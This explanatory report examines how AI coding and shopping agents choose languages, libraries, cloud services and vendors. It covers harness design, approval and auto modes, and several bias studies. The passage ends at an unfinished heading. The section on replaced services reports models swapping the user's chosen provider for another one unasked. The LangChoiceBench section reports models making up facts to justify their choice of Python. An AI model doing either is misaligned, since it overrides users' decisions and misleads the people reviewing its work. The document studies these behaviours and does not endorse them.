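# AI agents as gatekeepers over which software and vendors get used

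## How AI agents came to choose software and sellers

An AI agent is a language model that can answer questions and also use tools to run commands, edit files, open web pages or place orders. Coding agents, such as Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, read, write and run software. Shopping agents compare products and recommend or buy one for a user. Both kinds of work involve choosing among suppliers, which people did themselves until recently. If agents tend to choose certain suppliers for reasons unrelated to the user's needs, users may get worse products, and other suppliers may lose customers who never saw their names.

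A model on its own only produces text. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka describes an agent as a loop that uses a model together with tools, memory and feedback from its surroundings. The software that runs this loop, called the harness, supplies the model's standing instructions (the system prompt), its tools and any files of extra guidance. The same model can therefore behave differently in different harnesses.

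### One request, step by step

A developer with a half-finished web application might type "add a database" to a coding agent. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's work on such a request into three phases that blend into each other: gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

The agent starts by reading the project's files, including the manifest, which lists the project's dependencies (outside software that a program needs to run). If the manifest already lists PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, the agent has little left to choose. Ong, in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, quotes the part of Claude Code's system prompt that directs the model to use existing libraries and follow existing patterns. A new project has no patterns to follow, so in Ong's reading the choice then depends on what the model absorbed in training. The developer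 can easily settle the choice at this stage by naming a database in the request or in the project's instruction file.

Otherwise the agent has to find candidates. It may recall them from training, or search the web and read documentation. Each candidate it names along the way, which might include PostgreSQL, SQLite and MongoDB, is a mention, and the one it adopts is the pick. A request like this one usually takes several picks, because the program also needs a library to connect to the database and often a company that charges to host it.

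A person has the most influence just before the agent acts on its choice. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent researches and proposes a plan but normally doesn't edit the source code until the user approves. The user can send the plan back or, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, edit it in a text editor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans they see. But a session starts in plan mode only if somebody has set it to. The default is now auto mode, which encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions.

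The agent then installs the database library. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user for approval before running most commands, and users approve 97% of these prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. The 97% covers all kinds of commands, most of them probably routine, so the approval rate for new dependencies may differ. Anthropic takes the figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

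In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, printed some of its default rules as of March 2026. They allow the agent to install packages that the manifest already declares, but not "agent-chosen package names", because an attacker can publish a malicious package under a name close to a popular one. This is a safety check and does not cover whether another database would have cost less or suited the project better.

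Once the library is installed, the agent uses it to define tables and write queries, then runs the tests. Each file it adds makes the choice harder to reverse. The tests show that the database works, but most of the rejected candidates would have passed them too. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of a "like" button, where the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns something it believes works. The loop stops when the model judges the task complete or needs more context.

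The last step is the commit, which saves the change in the project's history. A pull request often follows, proposing to merge the change into the shared version of the code. This is traditionally when a colleague would question choices such as the database. Ong's firm Amplifying, which sells benchmarks to makers of developer tools, sampled 268 merged agent pull requests from July and August 2026 for its *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026). The sample included only public projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (users' bookmarks). In 54.5% of cases, no human other than the author had reviewed the change. Review rates varied a lot by product. Nearly all of the GitHub Copilot agent's merged pull requests had been reviewed, while most of Codex's had not. The developer who ran the agent may still have looked through the code without leaving a record of it.

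*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, and each prompt set off around ten actions by the agent. Anthropic counted "which approach to take" as planning and the choice of programming language as execution. Choosing a database resembles both, so it's not obvious which category it belongs in. The averages exclude non-interactive runs, in which nobody is present to steer the agent.

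Developers do not seem to think agents deserve this much latitude. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of the about 14,300 respondents who answered the question on trust said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. Only 6.6% said they trust it for many tasks including important work decisions. Choosing a database is an important decision, and developers may need to use one for months before they know whether they chose well.

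A shopping request runs through similar steps. When someone asks for running shoes under a certain price, the agent reads the request and any information it has about the user, searches one or more shops, reads listings, prices and reviews, and returns a shortlist or a single product. The user can intervene at the shortlist and again at the checkout, but may lose the second chance if the agent pays by itself, as new payment protocols for agents allow. A shopper still receives the shoes and can return them, whereas a developer may never learn which database the agent used.

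### Gatekeepers, defaults and self-preferencing

A gatekeeper is a party that suppliers must go through to reach customers, and it can therefore favour some suppliers over others. App stores and search engines are familiar examples. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) argues that personal agents could become more extreme gatekeepers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released such agents for consumers since mid-2026, and Colville worries that a dominant provider could charge merchants high commissions or steer purchases to partners and advertisers. He presents this as a forecast based on incentives, not a record of what agents have done. In coding, Claude Code has already been called a gatekeeper. Whether the label fits depends partly on how often developers overrule the agent, because a gatekeeper has little power if people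 routinely reverse its choices.

A default is the option that takes effect when nobody chooses another. Auto mode is one, and an agent's habitual pick works as another. A developer who types "add a database" without naming one gets the database the agent usually installs.

Self-preferencing means that a gatekeeper favours its own or an affiliated product over comparable rivals, intentionally or not. A coding agent whose developer also sells cloud hosting would be self-preferencing if it kept picking that hosting over equally good services, but not if it picked the hosting because it was better.

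### How widely people use agents

JetBrains, which makes programming tools and sells its own coding agents, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of them used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Claude Code led with 39% of developers, followed by GitHub Copilot with 21% and Codex with 16%. If one popular agent tends to choose certain software, its choices could therefore affect a large part of the profession.

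Developers in the same survey reported that agents fully wrote about 47% of the code they had produced for work in the previous month, according to JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). About 22% of developers put the share above 80%. The 47% is approximate because respondents answered from memory in broad bands, and the averages for fully agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%. Google's chief executive gave a higher figure in April 2026, saying that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

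Some agents sign their work, so public code offers a way to check their use without relying on people's memory. Amplifying found an agent's mark on 21% of 600 recent public pull requests. LangPop's *Which AI coding tools are actually used?* (2026) estimates that commits signed by Claude Code rose from about 130,000 a week in mid-2025 to about 4.1 million a week in mid-2026. The growth is hard to doubt, but the level is uncertain. LangPop's total for July 2026 is 9.4 million, which is roughly half that weekly rate, and Amplifying counted 2.5 million for a week in August. Both counts miss private code and agents that leave no signature.

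The evidence for shopping is weaker. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that traffic from AI services to US retail sites rose 91% in a year, and that these visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits, up from 17% a year earlier. Adobe, which sells analytics to retailers, counts people who click a link in an AI service and then buy for themselves. It doesn't report what share of total traffic came from AI services. *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026), from the trade publication The Agile Brand Guide, reports that one in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI, which may only mean asking a chatbot for ideas. Neither source's figures measure how many orders agents placed.

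### Why a pick might be skewed

If a coding agent is asked to "add a database" in a hundred new projects and picks the same product ninety times, that skew could have arisen in at least four ways.

One reason agents favour certain software is how often it appears in their training data. A model learns to predict text, so it is more likely to suggest a database with many tutorials and public projects than a newer rival. Ong considers this the biggest driver and notes that agents' preferences change as newer text enters training. He also describes a loop in which agents recommend the common tool, developers adopt it and publish more code that uses it, and later models train on that code. He says nobody at his firm has measured the whole loop.

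After that first stage, developers train their models further on worked examples, human ratings and tasks that software can grade. If most of the graded tasks use one database, the model gets most of its practice and reward with that database. A company could favour its own services on purpose, or by accident if its engineers built the tasks with the tools they had to hand. Outsiders can rarely inspect this training material.

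The harness can influence the choice even when the model stays the same. Ong lists the software preinstalled in Codex's cloud environment, including connection libraries for PostgreSQL, SQLite and MySQL. Network access is off while the agent works, so a database outside that list would be harder to use, though Ong has not isolated the effect. Suppliers can also publish "skills", files of rules that a user adds to an agent. The hosting company Vercel offers one with more than 40 rules for React, a toolkit for building web pages.

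The documentation, price pages, rankings and reviews an agent reads at the time may also influence its choice. Several suppliers now write documentation for models. Recommendations also spread from one source to another. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5 suggested particular web tools, and Ong notes that people copy such suggestions into system prompts, templates and blog posts, from which they enter training data.

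An agent may favour a product simply because it is better. PostgreSQL may win ninety times because experienced engineers would pick it too. But an agent also probably makes fewer mistakes with familiar software, so familiarity can benefit the user even when a rival is better on paper. Ong quotes Boris Cherny, Claude Code's founding engineer, on why his team built Claude Code with tools the model could already use well. When an agent picks familiar software, it is therefore hard to say whether the pick is biased.

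The ninety picks are what any of these explanations would predict, so counting more picks of the same kind won't decide between them. What helps is to change one thing, hold the rest fixed, and repeat the task often enough that ordinary variation between runs doesn't pass for an effect:

- To test for attachment to a name, give the agent the same specifications under invented names. If the preference disappears, it came from what the model had learned about the brand, though the result won't show at which stage of training.
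- To separate the first stage of training from the later ones, compare versions of the model from before and after. This needs access that usually only the developer has, unless the developer has released both versions.
- To test for a commercial tie, give the same task to models whose developers have no stake in the product. Their rate of picking it is the baseline.
- To test the harness, run one model in two harnesses, or change a single instruction or tool.
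- To test what the agent reads, edit one page or shuffle the order of the options.

A preference that survives all of these changes could still be a mistake, so testing for quality requires a different comparison. Researchers can offer the agent products that are identical except for the feature under test, so that a difference in quality can't explain its choice. They can also have an agent build the same project with each product and measure speed, cost and errors. The second method costs more, and its results depend on which agent builds the project.

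## Experiments on which languages, libraries and cloud services models favour

Several research groups have run the "add a database" test on a large scale. They give a model a programming task without naming any tool, repeat the request many times and count which tools it chooses. Most of these experiments send a single message to a model with no agent harness or existing project, so they measure the model's default choices without the influence that either can have.

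### Python and the familiar libraries

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models released between late 2022 and late 2024, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2. Most of the researchers are academics in London, but one works at GitHub, which sells a coding assistant.

The first experiment used tasks from six collections of programming problems, excluding any that named a language. Each model used Python for 90–97% of the tasks. Many of the problems are short exercises for which Python is a sensible choice, so this result alone isn't alarming. In one collection, whose tasks come from comments in Java code, both Claude models used Java more often than Python, so the content of a task can apparently override the tendency to use Python.

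A harder test used five projects in which speed or control over memory matters, such as a low-latency trading platform. The researchers asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for each project. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, or 58%, the paper's headline figure. JavaScript led in eight. No model ever used Rust, although it suits this kind of work. The researchers repeated the test with two of the models at different temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is), and this barely widened the range of languages.

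In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to list the best languages for the same projects. In just 7 of the 40 cases, a model's top recommendation matched the language it used most. GPT-4o-mini, for example, ranked C++ first for the trading platform and Python fifth, but wrote Python in all 100 runs.

A small change to the prompt closes much of this gap. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to list the best languages first and then use the list, it wrote the trading platform in C++ every time. Across three prompts of this kind and two models, the top-ranked language was the most used in 23 of 30 cases, compared with 3 of 10 for the same models without these prompts. So the models could to some extent identify which language suited the job, but often didn't use it unless the prompt told them to compare languages first.

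To test library choices, the researchers gave the models 525 Python tasks, each with a reference solution, and told them to use at least one external library. NumPy, a library for numerical work, was the clearest case of overuse. In 35–45% of the tasks where a model imported NumPy, depending on the model, the reference solution didn't use it. A reference solution is only one valid answer, though, so some of these imports were probably reasonable. Each model used just 32 to 39 different libraries, probably because of the tasks, since the reference solutions used only 34. Twist and colleagues found this narrow range surprising.

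In the open-ended projects, which are more informative, every model used SQLAlchemy, a library for working with databases, in at least 99% of its database projects. Flask, a web toolkit from 2010, appeared in 88% of the web servers and its 2018 rival FastAPI in 9%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI slightly more often than Flask. In the tasks that involved computation, pandas appeared in 58% and the newer Polars in none. The researchers chose FastAPI and Polars as rivals by how fast they were gaining stars on GitHub, which measures enthusiasm more than quality.

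### Cloud providers

Flask and FastAPI are free, but cloud services usually cost money, so a model's choice of service can affect a company's sales. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), a study by university researchers, looked at which companies' services models build into code. The project began when one of the researchers asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a bug in a speech program. The model replaced the open-source toolkit the researcher had chosen with Google's speech service.

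The researchers collected 30 scenarios, such as payment processing and cloud hosting, divided them into 145 specific requirements and found at least five services for each scenario. A program then filled in templates to produce 17,014 prompts covering six kinds of task. In the first, the model writes new code. In the other five, it receives code written by GPT-4o that already uses a particular service, and must debug it, translate it into Java, add unit tests, add a feature or remove code that does nothing. The researchers sent the prompts repeatedly to 2024 versions of seven models. They identified the provider in each response mainly from library names and web addresses, and did not run the code.

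To measure how unevenly a model spreads its picks in new code, they used the Gini index, which is better known as a measure of income inequality. If *n* providers appear in a scenario, and *xᵢ* is the number of times the model uses provider *i*, counting from the least used to the most used, then:

G = Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σxᵢ)

The index is 0 when every provider gets equal use and 0.8 when one of five providers gets all of it. The median across models and scenarios was 0.80, and the averages for individual models ran from 0.77 to 0.82. A high value does not require one provider to dominate, because the index counts every provider that any of the models used in the scenario. If three providers share the work equally and seven others get none, the index is 0.7.

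The models used Google's services in 78.7% of speech recognition programs and 89.8% of translation programs. No provider's services appeared in more than half of the programs for file storage or authentication. Google was the top choice in more scenarios than any other company, partly because it has a suitable service in 28 of the 30, compared with 20 for Amazon and 18 for Microsoft. In the 15 scenarios where all three compete, most models favoured Amazon most often, followed by Google. Gemini and Llama favoured Google, and Microsoft's services appeared in less than 8% of any model's code. Llama comes from Meta, so a model can favour Google without a commercial tie to it. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) tests for such ties directly.

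Some of the skew favours an open standard rather than a vendor. GPT-4o scored 0.85 on email because 80.4% of its programs used SMTP, the standard for sending mail. The template also asked for "open-source services", an unusual way to request a cloud product, and this may have affected the answers.

### When a model replaces the user's service

In the five tasks that supplied code, models replaced the user's service with another provider's in 11,582 of 571,057 responses, or 2.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate, at 3.9%. Most cases came from debugging and code translation, where models rewrite a lot of the code. The rate for adding tests or features was 0.3%. In one debugging case, the user's program called IBM's translation service and was missing a line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned a different program that used Google's translation and speech services.

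A rate of 2% is low for one request, but a developer may make hundreds, and the replacements are easy to miss. Zhang and colleagues showed 50 people with research or development experience some responses that contained a replaced service, without telling them to look for one. The participants judged the response acceptable in 87% of the votes. When the researchers pointed out a replacement, 60% said it undermined the user's right to choose.

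It's less clear that the replacements show favouritism. Google was the most common new provider, with 14.9% of replacements, and Microsoft was the one most often replaced, with 11.5%. But the providers that models switched to did not significantly match the ones they favoured in new code, as they should if the same preference drove both. Some replacements look more like simplification. The replacement rate was highest in data visualisation, at 12.1%, where a model may swap a paid service for a simpler, free Python library. The rate also varied a lot by provider. Models replaced Vercel's services in 16.0% of the cases where they appeared, but never replaced MongoDB or Twilio, even though each appeared in more than 4,000 cases.

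The researchers then tried seven added instructions to reduce the bias. For the tasks with existing code, they used a subset in which about half the prompts had previously triggered a replacement, so the starting rate was about 30% rather than 2%. The table shows the average across the seven models.

| Added instruction | Responses that replaced the user's service |
|---|---|
| None | 29.9% |
| Think step by step | 26.8% |
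| Do not change the service | 19.9% |
| Use this service from this provider (both named) | 10.0% |
| Treat groups equally and avoid stereotypes | 41.3% |
| Answer fairly and objectively | 43.6% |
| Answer quickly | 43.7% |

Naming the service worked best at preventing replacements, although the models still replaced it a tenth of the time. They replaced it more often when asked for fairness, but asking for a quick answer raised the rate just as much, so the wording about fairness probably wasn't the cause.

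For new code, general instructions to be fair or think carefully did not significantly reduce the skew. Only asking for five versions that used different services did, lowering the average Gini index from 0.86 to 0.76, but the user then had five programs to read. The instruction that worked best for existing code does not help with new code, because it requires the user to have already chosen a service.

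### How far training data explains the pattern

All of these results fit the idea that models repeat what is common in their training data, but neither study tested this by varying the data. Real-world popularity alone does not seem to explain how often models choose Python. Twist and colleagues point out that Python only became the language with the most contributors on GitHub in 2024, so an even sample of public code should contain a more balanced mix of languages than the models produce. They suspect that model developers favour Python when they select training data or in the later stages of training.

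The cloud results show a similar mismatch. According to a market report that Zhang and colleagues cite, Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%. The models used Amazon in more than 30% of their cloud hosting programs and Microsoft's Azure in 2%. But market share is a poor guide to what the training data contains. Many of Microsoft's customers may write in C#, while the prompts asked for Python. Without access to the training data, nobody can tell how often Azure appears in the Python code the models were trained on.

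*The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) links a programming language's popularity to how well models write it. The study gave five models 3,011 programming puzzles in each of nine languages. The prompt named the language, so the experiment doesn't measure which language a model would choose. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 79.8% of the puzzles on its first attempt in Python, 24.3% in Erlang and 20.8% in Racket. The link with popularity is weaker in the middle of the range. C ranked third in the study's popularity index, but DeepSeek-V3 did worse in C (67.8%) than in Go (76.8%), which ranked seventh, or Rust (71.2%), which ranked thirteenth.

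A similar gap appeared when coding tools running Claude 4 Sonnet or GPT-5 built 17 web applications with six sets of frameworks. The tools often finished within three attempts with the common frameworks, but many applications in the rarer ones took more than five attempts or never worked.

Gu and colleagues call this a Matthew effect, "the rich get richer", and argue that it reinforces the same loop between adoption and training data that Ong describes. The experiment only tests whether AI gives better help with popular tools. Popular languages also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as the quality of their tools and documentation, so the study can't show that the amount of training text causes the difference.

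One experiment did change a model's exposure. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied how seven models choose among tools that do the same job, a different task from writing code. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft and the rest at Oxford. They formed ten groups of five equivalent APIs (services that a program can call), for jobs such as weather forecasts or translation, and wrote 100 requests for each group. They ran each request five times, reordering the list each time so that every API came first once.

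The bias measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between each API's share of the picks and an equal share. With five APIs, it is 0 if the model spreads its picks evenly and 0.8 if it always picks the same one. The models scored between 0.25 and 0.37, which means that between a quarter and a bit over a third of their picks would have to move to make the shares equal. The same measure applied to places in the list gave 0.17 to 0.50. This position effect, a change in an option's chances due only to its place in the list, tended to be strong where the model had no clear favourite among the APIs.

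Replacing the APIs' names with random strings changed the models' choices less, and less predictably, than scrambling the APIs' descriptions did. This suggests that brand names weren't the main cause of the models' preferences. But the APIs came from an online marketplace and many are probably obscure, so the result may not apply to PostgreSQL or Amazon's cloud, which appear far more often in training data.

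To test the effect of exposure, the researchers continued training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens (fragments of words) of text full of descriptions of one API for identifying languages. That API's share of the picks rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training, and reached 12.8% by the end. This is the best evidence in these studies that exposure alone can create a preference, though it covers only one small model and one API. Even after heavy exposure, the API fell short of an equal share (20%) and was not the favourite, so something else must explain much of the remaining skew.

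Blankenstein and colleagues also tested a remedy, in which a second model lists the tools that can do the job and a program picks one at random. This spread the choices much more evenly across tools. The second model almost never listed an unsuitable tool but left out about 11% of the suitable ones. Picking at random only makes sense if the tools are equally good, which is rarely true of databases or cloud hosts.

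### The case for popular libraries

A model that picks a popular library may benefit the user, because popular libraries tend to have better documentation, more people finding and fixing bugs, and less risk that the maintainers will abandon them. Twist and colleagues acknowledge that well-established, actively maintained libraries often lead to more reliable code, and that Python is easy for beginners to read.

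The results from Gu and colleagues strengthen this reply. In some tasks, the tools needed one or two rounds of correction with mainstream software but often five to ten with niche software. For pairs such as Flask and FastAPI, neither study shows that anyone ended up with worse software.

The reply is weaker for programming languages. GPT-4o-mini, which was tested in both studies, solved 42.0% of the puzzles in Python and 41.7% in C++, so it seems to have been about equally good at both, at least in short programs. It ranked C++ first for the trading platform but wrote the platform in Python every time, which neither its skill nor its own recommendation explains.

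Good maintenance helps only if the model installs a maintained version. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) examined the library versions that ten models specify and found that at least nine of them often chose the same releases with known security flaws, such as version 2.31.0 of the popular Requests library. The paper attributes this to older releases appearing more often in training text and having had more time for people to discover their flaws. It infers this from the similarity between models and the age of the releases, because it could not vary the training data.

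### What newer models do

Developers have since replaced nearly all of the models in these experiments with much stronger ones. The most recent academic test of language choice is LangChoiceBench, published in August 2026 by Twist and others at King's College London. According to the blog post *LangChoiceBench and the Python Over-Selection Problem* (2026), they gave 25 models 28 projects in areas where Python is often a poor choice. All 25 overused Python, and models frequently recommended one language and then wrote in another. Smaller models with downloadable weights favoured Python more strongly than larger proprietary ones. The post gives no percentages for individual models, so it doesn't show how much the best ones still overuse Python.

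The researchers also read 9,826 records of the models' reasoning and found that models sometimes made up facts about the context to justify choosing Python. This complicates the earlier finding that asking a model to reason first brings its code into line with its advice, because reasoning can justify the usual choice as well as lead to a better one. An agent's explanation for choosing Python is therefore weak evidence of why it did.

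It's not clear that stronger models are less biased in general. Blankenstein and colleagues found less bias in larger models. Zhang and colleagues compared six models and found no relationship between their coding ability and how concentrated their picks were.

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), agents attempting AI research kept defaulting to popular libraries even when their instructions called for others. After an error, they often attributed it to the library and went back to versions they seemed to remember from training. A model's preferences can also depend heavily on context. When Amplifying put its questions to Kimi K3, a 2026 model from Beijing, in Chinese instead of English, the share of answers that named vendors from China's domestic market rose from about 1% to 32.5%. The model may have drawn on different training text, or it may have reasonably inferred that the user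 was in China.

Agents working in existing projects appear to use a much wider range of libraries, though this probably reflects the developers' choices more than the agents' own. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests by five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and counted 3,988 different external libraries. Only 1.3% of the pull requests added a new dependency. In most of the others, the agent was probably using libraries that the project's developers had already chosen.

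## Audits of coding agents at work in whole projects

A coding agent in a real project can read the existing code before it chooses anything, which the models in most of those prompt experiments couldn't do. Two companies, Amplifying and Armature, have tested what agents choose in this setting by giving them sample projects and open-ended requests. Both sell services to makers of developer tools, so they gain if those makers believe that agents' choices matter and that the right help can change them. Besides its benchmarks, Amplifying offers tests of whether new documentation helps agents use a product. Armature's *Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* (2026) opens with a disclaimer that the company "sells growth services to dev tools". According to Y Combinator's company profile *Armature*, the firm was founded in 2026 and has three staff. Most of the evidence comes from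 these two companies because little independent work of this kind exists.

### Claude Code's usual picks

In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) ran Claude Code with three models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) in four small new projects: a Python service, a command-line tool, an application that runs only in the browser, and a web application built with Next.js, a popular toolkit from Vercel. They wrote 100 requests that named no tool, with five phrasings for each of 20 categories. Typical requests were "i need a database, what should i use" and "add user authentication". Not every category suits every project, so they tested each model on 270 combinations of request and project, three times each, for a total of 2,430 responses. They reset the project after every response.

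A separate Claude Code agent then read each response and extracted the main recommendation. It found a recommendation in 2,073 responses (85%). In more than half of the others, Claude Code had asked a question or requested permission. A "pick" in this study therefore means the main recommendation in a response. Claude Code often installed the recommended tool as well, but some requests were only for advice, and the count doesn't separate installations from advice.

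In a few categories, Claude Code nearly always picked the same tool. It chose GitHub Actions in 94% of picks for automated testing and release, Stripe in 91% for payments, and shadcn/ui, a set of ready-made buttons and menus, in 90% for interface components. No other payment company was ever the main pick. In the remaining 9% of payment picks, Claude Code wrote a mock payment page itself.

Elsewhere the pick depended heavily on the project. For a database, Claude Code chose PostgreSQL 90% of the time in the Next.js application, but in the browser-only one it chose Supabase, a hosted service built on PostgreSQL, 70% of the time. For hosting, it always recommended Vercel for the two web applications and recommended Railway 82% of the time for the Python service. Some of these picks are weak evidence of a preference. Vercel develops Next.js, so it is an obvious host for an application built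 with it, and in one sample reply Claude Code justified GitHub Actions by noting that the project was already on GitHub.

The results are fairly stable. The same model chose the same tool in all three runs for 73% of requests, and rewording a request changed the most common pick about a quarter of the time. The extraction is less reliable. Ong and Vikati checked 50 extractions by hand and found about 85% correct. Errors at that rate can't overturn Stripe's lead, but they could reverse many smaller ones. In the Next.js project, for example, Opus 4.6 picked Inngest for background jobs five times and BullMQ four times.

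### Building instead of buying

Claude Code sometimes wrote a feature itself instead of picking a supplier. This happened most with feature flags, which are switches that turn part of a program on for some users and off for others. Several companies, including LaunchDarkly, sell them as a service, but Claude Code wrote its own in 69% of the responses where it made a clear pick. Those were 59% of its responses about feature flags, so it wrote its own in about 41% of all of them. It also wrote its own login system every time it made a pick for the Python service.

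Across all categories, custom code made up 12% of picks. Ong and Vikati reviewed 50 of these cases and found that about 80% were built from scratch and the rest were ambiguous, so the true share is probably closer to 10%.

Newer models more often write custom code instead of choosing an existing tool. *What Fable Actually Chooses*, which Amplifying published in July 2026, repeated the requests with Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Custom code made up 21.4% of Fable's picks and 20.5% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 11.0% for Sonnet 4.5. Fable also gave a clear pick more often than the older models, which could distort the comparison. But custom code also rose as a share of all 810 responses per model, from 9.5% for Sonnet 4.5 to 20.1% for Fable.

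| Share of picks that were custom code | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caching (keeping results for reuse) | 0% | 46% | 57% |
| Monitoring of errors and performance | 12% | 35% | 42% |
| Forms and validation | 18% | 59% | 48% |
| Login systems | 52% | 50% | 64% |
| Email | 32% | 32% | 34% |
| Feature flags | 66% | 75% | 71% |

Fable and Opus 4.8 agreed on whether to build or buy in 95% of the 248 requests that Amplifying compared, but on the exact tool in only 80%. Amplifying concludes that the tendency to build is common to the whole generation of models. That is plausible, but the firm tested the older models in February and the newer ones from June, so changes to Claude Code may also have contributed.

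For a program that runs on one machine, a small cache inside the project can be better than a separate caching service. Fable also often treated its own code as temporary. In 53 of 163 custom builds, it named a product that could replace the code later, and it named Redis, the standard caching software, for all 16 of its caches. Homemade login systems are riskier, and Amplifying advises developers to take a second look at them.

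The test conditions probably make agents write their own code instead of using a vendor more often than they otherwise would. In one reply, Fable said it had written its own login code because Supabase needs an account and keys "only you can create". Nobody is there to open an account during a benchmark, but a real user could do it in a few minutes. The wording of the request also matters. When asked which feature flag service to use, Fable picked PostHog nine times out of nine, so a benchmark with more questions of that kind would show less building.

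Armature's study used a simulated user and different projects but found a similar rate. According to Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026), Claude Code built its own solution in 19% of the sessions where that was possible, compared with about 10% for Codex and Cursor.

None of this shows a developer how to change the agent's habit. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, point out that no controlled experiment has examined what determines whether agents use existing libraries or write their own code. They have registered a plan for one in which Claude Code and Codex will build five programs, such as a web server and a message broker, in both Python and JavaScript. Some runs will include an instruction file that tells the agent to prefer existing libraries or to prefer custom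 code, and others will forbid particular libraries. The researchers will also check whether the agents tell the user about the libraries they add. They published the plan in June 2026, before the experiment had produced any results.

### How often different agents agree

Armature ran 16,893 sessions with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, using 1,163 variations of its requests, and had the agents implement their choices. It reports using 75 code repositories. Pinggy repeats that figure but also describes 51 codebases from 18 sectors, written in 10 programming languages. This report uses 75 for the study as a whole, since 51 may refer only to the published part of the data.

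The requests imitated four kinds of user, from someone with no software background who describes a symptom to a corporate engineer who lists compliance requirements. One copy of Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash played the user, and another checked the sessions afterwards and identified the winning tool. Armature published results from 5,292 sessions, 31% of the total, and says it may use the others later. If it was more likely to include sessions with a clear winner, the published shares would make the agents look more decisive than they were.

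Given the same task, all three agents chose the same vendor in 42% of cases. When asked to add a voice assistant, for instance, Claude Code used Twilio, Codex used OpenAI's service and Cursor used Vapi. Some of the disagreement between agents is ordinary variation between runs, since in Amplifying's February study the same model in the same project gave the same answer three times in a row for only 73% of requests.

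Web searching may explain some of the rest. Codex searched in 94% of sessions and restricted nine in ten of its searches to particular websites. Cursor searched in 67% and Claude Code in about 30%, though Claude Code's rate rose towards 80% in newer or less familiar sectors. An agent that searches can find a product launched after its training ended or notice that a price has changed. Searching also lets suppliers influence the choice through their own pages. Agents regularly chose Postmark over Mailgun, a rival email service, after reading that Mailgun's free plan keeps data for only one day. The evidence that this detail changed their choice comes partly from the reasons the agents gave, which may not be the real ones. Armature could test it by changing that line on a copy of the page and rerunning the sessions.

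Disagreement between agents affects how much power any one of them has. In payments, Stripe won nine in ten picks, so a rival gains little when a developer switches agents. With voice assistants, the developer's choice of agent may decide which supplier gets the customer.

### Asking in English or Chinese

An agent's pick can depend on the language of the request. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, put 60 questions to three agents in both English and Chinese. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, and the agents of two Chinese companies, Moonshot (Kimi K3) and Z.ai (GLM-5.2). The questions covered 12 product categories, each with at least one serious Chinese alternative to the usual Western product. The questions named no country or vendor, and all the traffic came from US internet addresses.

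In English, vendors that mainly serve mainland China received less than 2% of each model's picks. In Chinese, they received 20% of Claude's, 26% of Kimi's and 31% of GLM's. The extraction of picks was more reliable than in February. Two people or programs independently coded 60 responses and agreed on the main pick in 59.

Claude changed its top pick between the English and Chinese versions of a question in 30% of cases, Kimi in 47% and GLM in 61%. But between two runs of the same question, Claude also changed its pick in 21% of cases, Kimi in 30% and GLM in 35%. Language therefore accounts for roughly 10 percentage points of the change for Claude, 18 for Kimi and 26 for GLM.

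The agents seem to have been guessing where the user's customers were. In their Chinese answers, they usually kept the Western products and added a second set for users in China, often for practical reasons. Google's push notification service, for example, doesn't reach Android phones there. Chinese vendors made up more than half of every model's Chinese-language picks for text messages and notifications, but none of the picks for search software. The agents picked TiDB, a database from a Chinese company with customers worldwide, in all 48 answers to the two questions it suited best, whatever the language. The guess can be wrong, so a developer who writes in English but has customers in China may never hear of a service that works there.

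The choice of AI model didn't follow this pattern. When asked which model to build on, Claude Code named Anthropic in all 60 of its answers, 30 in each language. Kimi and GLM never named their own makers in English, but did so in about half of their Chinese answers. These results come from complete agents, so they can't show whether the model or its harness was responsible.

### Tools that agents mention but rarely pick

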